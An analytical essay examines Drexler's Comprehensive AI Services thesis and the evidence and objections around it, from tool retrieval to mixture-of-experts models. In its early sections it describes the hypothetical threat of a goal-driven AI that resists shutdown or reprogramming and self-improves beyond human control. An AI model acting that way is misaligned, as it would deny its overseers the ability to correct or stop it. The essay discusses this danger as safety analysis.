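# Drexler's thesis that AI services covering the space of tasks add up to general intelligence

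## What Drexler claimed and what he was arguing against

Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS, is a model of what very capable artificial intelligence might look like. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) as an alternative to the idea that general intelligence must arrive as a single machine with its own goals. He claimed that many fairly narrow AI systems, each good at some kind of task, would together amount to general intelligence, provided that some of them could build new systems for tasks the others cannot do. No single system would need to be generally intelligent, much as a large company can design an airliner although no employee could do it alone.

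Drexler, who made his name in nanotechnology, developed the model at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. One strand, on how to get trustworthy answers from untrusted machines, goes back to a conversation around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee. Drexler circulated the rest as a series of Google Docs between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to debates among AI safety researchers at the time. The institute published the collection as *Reframing superintelligence* in January 2019, according to Oxford's archive record. It has forty sections that often overlap, over some 200 pages, and Drexler admits in the preface that he made only a modest effort to make the terminology consistent. The thesis about generality is in Section 39, but several of its premises are in other sections.

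Drexler's examples come from the years before February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a single language model that could attempt several tasks without separate training for each. In those earlier years, a network that recognised faces could not translate a sentence or play Go.

### The single agent

The picture Drexler opposed is older than modern AI. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human (quoted in Bostrom, 2014). Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence*, examines at length the threat of one AI system improving itself until nobody can stop it from pursuing its goals. Drexler's report directly addresses some of the book's concerns.

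Researchers usually modelled the machine's goals by treating it as a utility maximiser. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and the maximiser takes the action with the highest expected number. The model seemed hard to avoid because John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had proved that any agent whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of such a function.

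The danger comes from the intermediate goals that almost any ambitious goal would require. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. For example, a brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on one beach. He also argued that agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones, known as instrumental subgoals. An agent is more likely to achieve a future goal if it continues to exist and keeps that goal. The sand-counting machine would therefore have a reason to resist being shut down or reprogrammed, even without any ill will towards people.

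Drexler uses the term "AGI agent", after "artificial general intelligence", for a single AI system that does most cognitive tasks itself in pursuit of open-ended, long-term goals. The term *unified agent* is clearer. Drexler expects that somebody will build a unified agent unless others actively prevent it, but he objects that people treat it as the natural form of advanced AI when it is one design among many.

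Drexler traces the mistake to the rational-agent model, which began as an idealised description of human decision-makers. Theorists removed human values and limits from the model but kept the mind's role of steering a creature through life. They also kept other biological assumptions, such as that an AI will exist continuously as an individual and learn from its own experience. Engineers can instead pool data from thousands of copies of a system, train a new version centrally and run it only when someone needs it.

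Drexler's slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, set the two pictures side by side. Some of the contrasts, lightly reworded:

| | Unified agent | AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Typical form | Distinct agents | Networked services |
| Standard for judging actions | One global utility function | An objective for each task |
| Default goals | Resources and autonomy | Completion of the task |
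| Effect of stronger optimisation | More power and generality | More effectiveness and focus |
| Source of runaway improvement | An agent that improves itself | Automated AI research |

As the last row shows, Drexler keeps part of Good's scenario. He agrees that AI could speed up AI research, perhaps explosively. But that research consists of many loosely connected jobs, such as devising training algorithms, searching for network designs and building benchmarks, and he thinks none of them requires universal competence. AI can therefore improve through the field's tools, without any machine rewriting itself.

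### Services, and what a translator knows

In this model, a *service* is an AI system that performs a task with a bounded result, using bounded time and resources. Drexler describes services this way in the overview of his report, and Rohin Shah's 2019 summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, turns the description into a definition. In CAIS, general intelligence is a property of an expanding set of services, including the service of developing new ones.

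Drexler's favourite example is language translation. A translator turns one string of characters into another. Doing this very well would require vast knowledge, such as chemistry for a chemistry textbook and human motives for a novel, with no obvious limit. Drexler points to Google's neural translation system of 2016, which approached the quality of average human translators. A variant with 278 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) handled twelve language pairs. Sentences with the same meaning produced similar internal patterns whatever their language, which Drexler takes as a sign that the network had begun to represent meaning apart from any one language. Yet the system had no goal beyond translating the sentence it was given, and more knowledge would improve the translation without broadening the task.

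This is also Drexler's answer to Bostrom, and it relies on Bostrom's own thesis that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If so, a highly intelligent system can have a very small goal. Instrumental subgoals such as gathering resources arise for agents whose final goals concern the future, but pursuing them would be wasted effort for a system that only has to finish a paragraph.

Drexler leaves open how many tasks are naturally like translation. He also describes one that isn't, unconstrained profit maximisation by autonomous corporations, and thinks that applying the same broad understanding of the world to it could create enormous risks. Translation is therefore good evidence that wide knowledge and a narrow task can go together, but it offers little evidence about how often they will.

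A service can also be an agent. In his 2018 London talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said he would call a system an agent if it is best thought of as directed towards goals, does some planning and interacts with the world. Self-driving cars meet that description, and he also counts them as services because each trip is a bounded job. The distinction that matters to him is between bounded and open-ended goals, though he concedes that it is not sharp.

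### Learning and competence

The argument also depends on separating two meanings of "intelligence". People call a child intelligent for learning quickly, even if the child isn't yet good at anything in particular, and they call an expert intelligent for being able to solve hard problems now. Drexler observes that if a drug stopped the expert from forming new long-term memories, the expertise would remain and we would still recognise it.

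Learning and performing tasks nearly always go together in humans, but machine learning engineers routinely separate them. A training algorithm adjusts a network over many examples, and the developers then release the network as fixed software that does its job without learning anything further. Even in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards, the rewards shape behaviour during training and are not used once the trained system is at work.

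The split lets Drexler separate the two kinds of generality. The services that develop other services can have the ability to acquire new skills, while their products have the skills themselves, without any product needing to be able to learn everything. In the 2018 talk he also doubted that "learning everything" describes a coherent training task. He asked what single reward would teach one system organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots, and thought it more natural to see these as a bundle of separate tasks.

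Shah, a safety researcher who is broadly sympathetic to the model, did not find this a satisfactory answer to the usual worries. Those worries typically concern systems that keep learning or planning while in use, and a network with access to an external memory might do so even after its training has ended. This objection seems right. Drexler shows that developers can separate learning from competence, and that in 2018 they normally did, but whether they continue to do so depends on future engineering choices.

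### The argument for generality

Drexler does not lay his argument out as a list. Gathered mainly from Sections 3, 38 and 39, it goes like this:

1. Broad competence, in people and in machines, rests on a division of labour among narrower competences.
2. Given a task, a system can find a service suited to it.
3. Creating a new service is itself a task, and services can perform it.
4. A set of services that includes the creation of services can therefore extend itself to any task.
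5. General intelligence is the capacity to learn and apply an indefinitely broad range of knowledge and capabilities. A set that can extend itself to any task has this capacity, so the set is generally intelligent.

Section 38 gives the evidence for the empirical premise about division of labour. Human achievements beyond the reach of any individual come from organisations of specialists. A chemical company needs organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations, and these bodies of knowledge depend on each other so little that different people can learn them in parallel. Drexler also cites a machine learning example, a 2017 translation system built as a "mixture of experts". One component passes each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks chosen from a pool of thousands. The small networks started out alike and specialised during training, though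 nobody had assigned their specialties.

The evidence from human specialisation is strong but may not apply to machines. Drexler acknowledges that people specialise partly because they learn slowly and live for a limited time, and he says only that "analogous considerations apply" to machines. The mixture of experts does show division of labour inside an AI system. But the experts were parts of one network, trained together on one task, so the example fits a single large model with internal specialists about as well as it fits a market of separate services.

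Whether a system can match tasks to services is also an empirical question, one of engineering. Drexler proposes giving tasks and services positions in a shared space, where the system would find the services nearest to a request.

The claim about creating services has two parts. The first is that building a service is a task, which is little more than a description of what developers do. The second is that AI systems can perform this task for any new service someone might want. This is a large empirical claim, and the argument depends mostly on it. Drexler could point to automated methods that, by 2017, were finding network designs and training settings that matched or beat those of human experts. But he also wrote that people still had to define the search space, and that deeper innovations would depend on human insight for some time. For the rest, he openly assumes that advances in AI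 will let machines take over all human tasks bit by bit. AI development consists of human tasks, so a reader who accepts this assumption has already accepted most of the conclusion.

Drexler argues that the services that develop AI services are themselves products of service development, so the question of what builds the builders leads to a regress that is "loopy, not infinite". Toolmaking already works this way, since machine tools make the parts for machine tools.

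The step to "any task" follows if service creation has no gaps. Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety and had read the drafts, questioned that condition in the comments under Shah's summary. His example was a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. There is little past data to train on, and the difficulty is that the next technology will differ from the last. A narrow system would probably miss what was new. A general-purpose reasoner might not, but anyone who had one could use it in place of many narrow services. Shah replied that he could not say how to implement such a service. He read CAIS as an extrapolation from how AI had progressed so far, which suggested that AI would perform more and more complex tasks without a general reasoner. Dai's example does not refute Drexler, since a general reasoner that answers one bounded question at a time would still fit the definition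 of a service. But it does suggest that some services might have to be very broad, in which case less of the generality would come from the collection of services.

The last step of Drexler's argument is true by definition, as he more or less says in Section 39.11. He writes there that CAIS differs from the familiar picture of artificial general intelligence "chiefly in terminology, concreteness", and in dropping the assumption that integrated intelligence must be a unitary agent. His definition is fair, since Bostrom describes general intelligence in machines as common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains, which does not rule out a machine made of many parts. A collection of unconnected programs would not qualify, so Drexler includes a service that coordinates the others and gives the user a single interface.

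Drexler says that the "C" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI, so anyone who names a task beyond the reach of CAIS has either misunderstood the model or rejected it as infeasible or incoherent. A drawback of this definition is that no list of missing services can count against the thesis, because each is one that the system has yet to build, and a critic has to argue that the system would fail to build it.

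### General, competitive, safe

Drexler claims that a system of services would be general, that it could compete with a unified agent, and that it would be safer. Readers often treat these as one claim, but in Section 39 he argues only for generality. He argues that services could compete mostly in Sections 11 to 13, where he contends that unified agents offer no compelling value. He argues for safety in several places, including his discussions of utility maximisation in Section 6 and instrumental subgoals in Section 19.

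Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. A set of services might be able to do everything but be slower or cost more than one well-trained system. Shah holds roughly this view. He expects comprehensive services to come first, and a single agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody can build one. Generality also doesn't guarantee safety, because comprehensive services would include the service of building a dangerous unified agent, as Drexler himself points out. The workshop slides describe the framework as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", and the prescriptive part is advice that developers may not follow.

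There is some dependence in the other direction. If services could not cover the whole range of tasks, there would be valuable work that only a unified agent could do, and people would have a reason to build one even if they thought it risky.

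## How tasks would be matched to services and gaps filled

Drexler's argument for generality needs a system that can find a suitable service for a task, or make one if none exists. In Section 39 of the Future of Humanity Institute report, he explains how both might work. He proposes a way to picture what a collection of services can and can't do, and a technique for matching tasks to services. A program would represent tasks and services as lists of numbers and look for services whose numbers resemble those of the task. Drexler is more confident in the picture, and writes that it would still be useful even if another matching technique turned out to be better.

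### Task space

Tasks can be pictured as points in a space where similar tasks lie close together. Labelling the objects in a street photograph is close to labelling the objects in a desert photograph, and both are far from playing Go. Each service covers the region of tasks it can perform, which Drexler calls a tile. Broader services have larger tiles, and a gap between tiles represents a service that nobody has built yet.

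The space of tasks needs many dimensions because tasks differ in many ways. Drexler's list includes subject matter, kind of output, how quickly the answer must come and whether the application is safety-critical. Two tasks can therefore share a subject and still need different services.

Drexler also argues that developers have less reason to make any single model as general as possible. If a system can send each task to the right service, the range of tasks covered by all the services matters more than the range covered by any one, and many narrow services can together cover a wide range.

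### Embeddings and lookup

Drexler suggests using embeddings to match tasks to services. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents an item, and similar items get vectors that are close together. A network that classifies photographs, for example, gives two pictures of dogs nearby vectors. Developers can also train networks to place different kinds of items in the same space, so that a recipe is near photographs of the dish. Drexler would place tasks and services in a shared space too, ideally so that the distance between a task and a service predicts how well the service performs the task.

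The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

sim(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two vectors. The score is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In a space with many dimensions, two random vectors nearly always score close to 0, so a score well above 0 suggests a real relationship.

To find a service for a task, a program compares the task's vector, called the *query*, with a stored *key* for each service. It returns the nearest key's *value*, which here is the service itself. Drexler calls this proximity-based access. If the values are vectors, the program can blend several of them, giving more weight to those whose keys are closer to the query.

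Neural networks already do a lot of this matching internally. Attention, the mechanism at the centre of modern language models, compares each word's query with the keys of other words to decide how much of their values to mix in. Some image classifiers can learn a new category from one example. They store the picture's embedding as a key and its label as the value, and later give that label to pictures with similar embeddings. Drexler's other main example is the mixture-of-experts translation system of 2017.

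These examples are good evidence that networks can learn to do lookup and that lookup is useful, but weaker evidence that it would work for whole services. Attention retrieves information about a sentence and the image classifier retrieves a label, whereas Drexler's system would have to retrieve a capability that somebody else may have built for another purpose. He acknowledges this stretch and calls his use of "services" here an "elastic umbrella".

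Existing search algorithms are fast enough to match tasks to services. Drexler cites a 2017 algorithm that could find 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds on a single processor. He reports that the Chinese company Alibaba used it to recommend products, with billions of items and customers.

### A small example

An invented space with three axes (vision, language and planning) and four services is enough to show what lookup does. Every vector has length 1, so the cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their coordinates.

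| Service | Position | Score for "describe this photo in French" (0.6, 0.8, 0) | Score for "plan a robot's route from camera images and a spoken order" (0.48, 0.36, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene labeller | (1, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| English-French translator | (0, 1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| English image captioner | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 | 0.6 |
| Go player | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 |

For the photo, the captioner scores highest, at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. But it writes in English, so the job needs the captioner and then the translator, and the scores don't show that two services are necessary or which should go first. Working that out takes an orchestrator, a component that splits a job into parts, assigns them to services and combines the results. Drexler expects high-level services to delegate and coordinate in this way, but matching embeddings is not enough for them to do so.

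Suppose the system accepts only services that score at least 0.9. None does for the robot task, so the task falls in a gap. This is the right result, since the nearest service is the Go player, which is useless for steering a robot. However, the Go player's score of 0.8 is the same as the translator's score for the photo task, where the translator was indispensable. Any threshold that lets in the translator also lets in the Go player. A trained embedding with hundreds of dimensions would do better than this toy example, but the system would still need a threshold for how near a service must be to a task.

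### Filling the gaps

Drexler proposes two ways to handle tasks that fall between tiles. The first is metalearning, or learning how to learn, which lets a system master a new task with little extra data or training. A metalearning system might take the robot task, train a network for it and add the result to the collection. Drexler treats such a system as a very broad tile with a long delay. The first user has to wait, and somebody has to pay for the data and computing power, but later users with similar tasks get an ordinary service. The closest existing network may be a good starting point for further training, even if it can't do the new task itself.

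If no metalearning system can handle the task, it would be passed to systems that automate AI research and development. These would search for new network designs, training algorithms and data sets, either to build the missing service or to improve the metalearning. Drexler expects them to be even broader than the metalearning systems, and more expensive.

The first-use cost matters less if many people want the same service. If a new service costs F to create and c each time it runs, then n uses cost an average of F/n + c each. A translator for a common language pair spreads F over millions of uses, but a service built for a one-off task costs F + c for its single use. Wei Dai's example of forecasting how disruptive a new technology will be is close to a one-off task.

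The claim to generality depends much more on these backstops than on the tiles. A service with a threshold of 0.9 covers 5 per cent of all possible directions in three dimensions, but less than one part in 10³⁵ in 100 dimensions. Real tasks cluster, so a modest number of services could still cover most of what people ask for, but nobody could build enough tiles of that size to cover every possible task.

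The system's generality depends on its ability to fill gaps between existing services. A system that started with only a fully reliable AI research service would still be general, although very slow at first. If it had a million services but no way to fill gaps, it would be a large but fixed set of programs.

Drexler writes that a task in a gap "may still fall within the scope of a reliable metalearning process", a claim that depends mostly on the process being reliable. His evidence in Section 39 is fairly thin. He cites a survey of metalearning, and work in which researchers embedded network designs in a continuous space and improved them by following gradients. This makes automated design plausible, but it doesn't establish that the process would work for any task. The task-space picture therefore shows where Drexler assumes that AI can build whatever service is missing, but gives little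 independent support for that assumption.

### Agents that search for tools

Something close to Drexler's matching mechanism is now in everyday use. Language-model agents can call *tools*, which are mostly ordinary programs for jobs such as searching the news or managing a server. There may be too many tools to list in the model's prompt, so developers often embed the user's request and each tool's description as vectors, and include only the tools whose descriptions are closest to the request.

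There is a simple reason to expect this to get harder as the catalogue grows. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) includes a proof for the case of one right tool among N. If f(s) is the probability density of the right tool's score, and F(s) is the chance that a given wrong tool scores below s, then the probability of picking the right tool is

P(N) = ∫ f(s) F(s)ᴺ⁻¹ ds

As long as the scores of right and wrong tools overlap, each added tool makes the search less likely to succeed. For instance, if each wrong tool had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of outscoring the right one, the search would succeed 91 per cent of the time with 100 tools and 37 per cent with 1,000.

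In *Plan or Retrieve First?*, Zhang, Surana and colleagues (2026) at Apple measured a gentler but still large decline. They searched a catalogue of up to 46,984 functions and kept the five nearest to each request. When one tool could serve the request, these five included 65 per cent of the functions in the reference solution with 1,000 functions in the catalogue, but only 38 per cent with the full catalogue. For requests that needed several tools of the same category, the share fell from 34 to 14 per cent. The reference solutions used more than five functions on average, so five results could not include them all. This limit lowers the absolute figures, but it does not explain as easily why they fell as the catalogue grew.

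The team also tried having a language model describe hypothetical tools for a request, then searching for real tools that resembled them. This helped when a request needed several tools of one category, but hurt when it needed only one tool. For a request about crime news in Germany, the model described a generic news search, and the resulting search missed a tool called "German Police and Crime News Live", which a direct search had found.

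Similarity was also a poor guide to whether a match was correct. For single-tool requests, the imagined tools had an average cosine similarity of 0.874 with correct matches and 0.872 with incorrect ones. This is a serious problem for the backstops, because a system has to recognise that no service covers a task before it can send the task to metalearning. In the same experiments, when the search found none of the right functions, the model went ahead with wrong ones about 70 per cent of the time.

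Some apparent failures occur because benchmarks mark suitable tools as wrong. *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that for 68 per cent of the individual steps in one benchmark, at least one tool marked wrong would have done equally well. Counting these alternatives as correct raised the ranking scores of eight retrievers by five to seven points on average, which is far from enough to eliminate the problem.

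*Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that had run at Alibaba Cloud for eight months. With 3,616 tools, embeddings alone put the right one among the top 15 results 83.1 per cent of the time. Adding keyword matching raised this to 98.2 per cent, because embeddings tend to blur exact product names and parameters. The language model then chose the right tool 81.6 per cent of the time, up from 72.1 per cent with embeddings alone. Requests that consisted only of an identification number remained difficult because they contain almost no meaning to embed. Drexler had allowed for selection criteria that distance between embeddings does not capture well, so the benefit of keywords is stronger evidence against relying on embeddings alone than against his proposal.

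Finding the right tools is harder when a job needs several. *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (Zhang, 2026) measured how often a search returned every tool that a request needed. Across 7,961 requests, with ten results allowed, the methods succeeded for 58 to 67 per cent of requests that needed one tool, but for only 8 to 17 per cent of those that needed four or more. On a separate group of 345 requests involving everyday apps, two plain embedding searches found every needed tool 2 and 6 per cent of the time, even with 16 results.

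A necessary tool may not resemble the request. Someone who asks for a song to be added to a playlist doesn't mention logging in or finding the playlist's ID. A language model that searched the catalogue step by step, making a median of 31 calls per request, found all the necessary tools for 30 per cent of the app requests. Its most common failure was to find the tool the user had asked for and stop before finding the ones that supplied its inputs.

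Zhang then gave an agent the tools a trained retriever had found for 60 tasks. The agent succeeded on all 21 tasks for which the retriever had found all the correct tools, and on 2 of the other 39. When given the correct tools for those 39, it succeeded on 26. As in the French photo example, most of the failures came from the search rather than the difficulty of the tasks.

The retriever trained on 90 example requests for the same catalogue found complete sets for 33 per cent of the app requests. This gives some support to Drexler's proposal to train the representations of tasks and services together. But *LoSemB* (2025) reports that trained retrievers generalise poorly to tools that weren't in their training data, and that keeping them accurate as a catalogue changes usually requires resource-intensive retraining. At Alibaba Cloud, a retriever trained on another catalogue did worse than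 untrained embeddings. A system that keeps filling gaps would regularly add services that its retriever hadn't been trained on.

Current systems test a weaker version of Drexler's mechanism, so none of this rules it out. They mostly embed a tool's written description, and *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) notes that poorly specified descriptions become hard to tell apart in a large catalogue. Drexler instead wanted each service's position to reflect how well it performs each task. Learning those positions would require performance records for many pairs of tasks and services, and a new service has no record.

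### Experts inside one model

Mixture-of-experts models have done much better than tool search at matching on a huge scale. Many large language models now use the design from Shazeer and colleagues' *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), the source of Drexler's translation example. The larger model in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3 per cent, for each token (a word or part of a word).

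Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, set out the standard calculation. A component called the router multiplies the token's vector x by a learned vector wᵢ for each expert i, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

gᵢ(x) = exp(wᵢ · x) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · x)

The layer keeps the few experts with the highest weights and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight. This is almost the lookup Drexler described, with the token as the query, each expert's vector wᵢ as the key and the expert's output as the value. But the first few layers of DeepSeek-V4 assign experts by a fixed formula based on the token's ID number, not by similarity.

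The evidence fits less well with the idea of an expert as a tile, because each expert seems to handle scattered kinds of text. For each expert, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 text features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and grouped them by meaning. If an expert had one coherent specialty, its features would all fall into one group. In the open model gpt-oss-20b they fell into 11.3 groups on average, while random assignment would give about 16.6.

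Researchers still disagree about how much experts specialise. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) argues that much of their apparent specialisation by subject is illusory, while *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts with precise jobs, including one that responds to legal and patent citations. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to reconcile these findings by looking at neurons, the individual units inside each expert. They identified the most important 6.25 per cent of neurons for subjects such as medicine and computer code. Two samples of text on the same subject shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, compared with 15 to 24 per cent for samples on different subjects. This indicates that neurons do specialise by subject, but the groups they form don't match the division into experts.

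These models support Drexler's claim that learned lookup can divide labour efficiently. They provide much less evidence about a collection of independent services, since the experts learn together and none has to be useful by itself. Training also usually discourages uneven use of the experts, which can lead the router to spread even a single subject among many of them, whereas no such pressure would lead an independent translation service to take on a share of the medical questions.

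DeepSeek-AI also builds something more like Drexler's services. After the initial training of *DeepSeek-V4*, the company trains separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding. It then trains a single model to imitate all the specialists, and releases that one.

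## Whether specialised services can compete with a unified agent

A collection of services could be fully general and still lose to a unified agent that did the same work better, faster or more cheaply. Drexler thinks this is unlikely. He argues in Section 12 of his report that unified agents would offer little extra, and in Section 13 that they would be more complex than services.

### Drexler's case

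People value an AI system for what it does, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or caring for a patient. Drexler concludes that what matters in practice is the scope, quality and reliability of the available services, and the time, money and human effort needed to get them. No single service needs every competence, and services that develop other services can meet customers' demand for new ones. He expects curiosity and long-standing ambition to draw some people to unified agents anyway, but argues that military and economic competition don't in themselves require such agents.

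Like a collection of services, a unified agent would have to develop new capabilities and coordinate them, but it would do so inside one opaque system. Drexler finds it hard to see what would be gained by compressing so much into a single agent. Keeping the parts separate lets developers test each one, reuse those that work and make rival versions compete. Many people have the intuition that agents would be more integrated, flexible or efficient. In an email that Shah posted under his summary, Drexler attributed this intuition to "an illusion of simplicity".

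This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a unified agent would be general without extra work, but it doesn't show that the agent would be harder to build. Commenting on the same summary, Wei Dai asked why somebody couldn't connect a planning service to one that carries out the plans, and give the pair internet access. He couldn't see where the extra complexity would come from. Shah answered that Drexler probably wouldn't call the result a unified agent, because nobody would have trained the whole system towards one long-term goal. If so, Drexler's claim covers fewer systems than it seems to, and an agent assembled from services could be both valuable and easy to build.

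### Tools that become agents

A well-known argument on the other side, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, predates Drexler's report. It responds to a proposal to keep AI safe by limiting it to giving information. Such a "tool AI" would be like Google Maps, which suggests a route but leaves the driving to a person. Gwern argues that agents, which act on their own, would be more intelligent and more economically useful than such tools.

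The economic argument is that the human becomes the bottleneck. Suppose a person accounts for a share h of the time a job takes, and the machine's part becomes s times faster. By Amdahl's law, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If a human overseer takes up half the time a trading firm needs to make a decision, a tenfold faster algorithm speeds up the whole process only 1.8 times, and no algorithm can more than double its speed. People can also lower the quality of the work. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games.

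Gwern also argues that learning to act makes a system better at inference, partly because it can choose which data to learn from. Suppose a system has to find the point on a line where the labels change from "no" to "yes", to within a thousandth of the line's length. It needs about a thousand examples if they are chosen at random, but only ten if it can get the label at the midpoint of the remaining interval each time. Gwern's real-world example is the Go program AlphaGo, which reached professional level by learning to predict human moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

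Finally, an agent can always choose not to act, which turns it into a tool, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern calls this a trivial proof, on the condition that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof concerns only the best possible performance and doesn't account for the drawbacks of the extra generality.

These arguments are strong against tools that only give advice, but Drexler's services can act. A self-driving car is a service in his sense, and it has no human driver to slow it down. Gwern later added Drexler's report to the essay's reading list, with the note that "narrow-domain tool AI will nevertheless win out economically". That description leaves out the services that are agents. The proof also works in both directions, because comprehensive services include providing agents.

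As for better inference, Shah pointed out in the comments on his summary that some services could be designed to improve cognition. One service might choose the training data for another, for example, so the collection of services could improve without any agent that improves itself. But Shah agreed with Gwern overall because he expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services.

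### Dividing up the work

Shah expected those gains because of the success of end-to-end training, in which developers train one network to turn raw input into final output instead of dividing the job into stages that people design. He observed that end-to-end training had done better than structured designs in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be doing so in robotics. Structured services need less computing power, which gives them a head start, but he expected integrated systems to replace them gradually as computing power, data and model capacity grew.

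Drexler accepts end-to-end training for individual services, but holds that the best way to build broad capabilities is to combine focused ones. The dispute is therefore about how much a single training process should cover. One commenter on Shah's summary suggested a compromise in which services such as translation and keyboard correction share a language model and send error signals back to it. Shah broadly agreed that such designs were possible, but expected the shared model to become harder to interpret.

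Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, doubts that many complex tasks divide into separable parts. To write his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote about them. Ngo accepts modules but objects to requiring that people specify, or at least understand, what each one does, because people don't know which internal structures work best. Without that requirement, he notes, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service.

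Drexler's favourite examples of divided labour, such as a chemical company, involve jobs that specialists can do largely separately, while the parts of Ngo's essay depended on each other throughout. Both kinds of work are common, so neither example shows whether specialised services or a unified agent would do better in general.

### Shared abilities and shared models

Even if tasks divide neatly, the services that perform them may need the same abilities. People use mostly the same mental faculties for very different jobs. If AI services do too, Ngo expects merging them to be more efficient. It would be more efficient still if the merged system could learn new tasks as quickly as people do, since developers wouldn't have to keep retraining it. But he thinks such a system would no longer be a service, and concludes that metalearning is very important but fits CAIS badly.

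Drexler includes metalearning as a backstop that fills gaps between services. This fits his definition of a service but doesn't fully answer the point about efficiency, because a system that keeps each new skill can use it to learn the next. He would presumably reply that central training on pooled experience has the same benefit. Language models have since blurred the distinction, because they can learn a simple task from a few examples in a prompt without retraining.

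In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett raised a related objection. He had understood Drexler's report to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. He argued that this might have made sense with the small training budgets of 2018, but would be extremely wasteful for models that cost far more to train. Developers now usually adapt a foundation model, a large model trained once on broad data, to many tasks.

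Barnett illustrated the difference with invented costs. Suppose automating any one task separately costs $1 trillion, but a company could instead spend $999 billion on a general model and then $1 billion to adapt it to each task.

| Tasks automated | Cost with separate models | Cost with a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2 | $2 trillion | $1.001 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |

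Automating the first task takes the same amount of resources with or without a shared model, but with one, each later task takes a thousandth as much. Automation could then spread quickly from almost no tasks to almost all of them.

The economist Robin Hanson had long argued that innovation rarely comes in lumps big enough for one small system to leap far ahead of the rest of the world. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), he describes Drexler's report as a similar argument about tasks, and interprets Shah and Ngo as predicting that efficiency will create large lumps. He compares this view with Marx and Engels's prediction that a few giant firms would come to dominate capitalism. Firms tend to keep work in-house if it needs close coordination with their main business or is hard to specify in a contract, but Hanson argues that smaller tends to be more efficient without such reasons.

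The comparison with firms is useful but imperfect, because a firm usually has to hire more people to double its output, whereas a company can copy a trained model for almost nothing. Barnett's conclusion, though, depends heavily on the cost of adaptation. If the general model cost $500 billion and each adaptation another $500 billion, ten tasks would cost $5.5 trillion, a saving of less than half. Barnett himself noted that the GPT models had become more general gradually, and that the speed of the change was still debatable. He also expected some specialisation to survive because general models cost more to run. A company that only needs translation, for example, would have reason to adapt a model to that task and compress it.

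Drexler revisited his report in the same year and argued that general capabilities make specialisation easier. Developers can give a general model a focused role through further training or instructions, and the result can be better, cheaper and more reliable at its task. But he conceded that language models significantly, though not decisively, weaken his argument about complexity, because they show that one system can have a very broad range of abilities. He also thought that general agents might be easier to achieve than he had believed. He wrote that the task-space picture in Section 39 was relatively flat, and that more stable patterns of delegation matched current developments more closely.

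This reply keeps the prediction that people will mostly use AI for bounded tasks, but loses much of the earlier reason for it, because a few general models could provide most of the services without dividing the work among narrow ones.

### Choosing between models

Researchers have tested the value of a varied collection by building routers, programs that send each question to one of several models. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods, using 33 models and 21 sets of questions in all. In the tests with 13 leading models, GPT-5 had the highest average accuracy. The best routers improved on it by up to 4 per cent, or matched it at up to 31.7 per cent lower cost. Several others did not beat GPT-5, and a commercial router, which chose from its own pool of models, scored 24.7 per cent lower.

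Choosing the best model for each question would have done much better. Tests with 20 smaller models included 410 questions that at most three of them could answer, and two of the leading routers got less than a quarter of these right. Even with perfect choices, adding models brought diminishing gains, and a well-chosen small group could beat a larger random one. This suggests that a few good models with different strengths may be more useful than a very large group. A model's intended purpose could also be misleading. Li and colleagues found that Fin-R1, built for financial reasoning, was among the leaders on coding tests.

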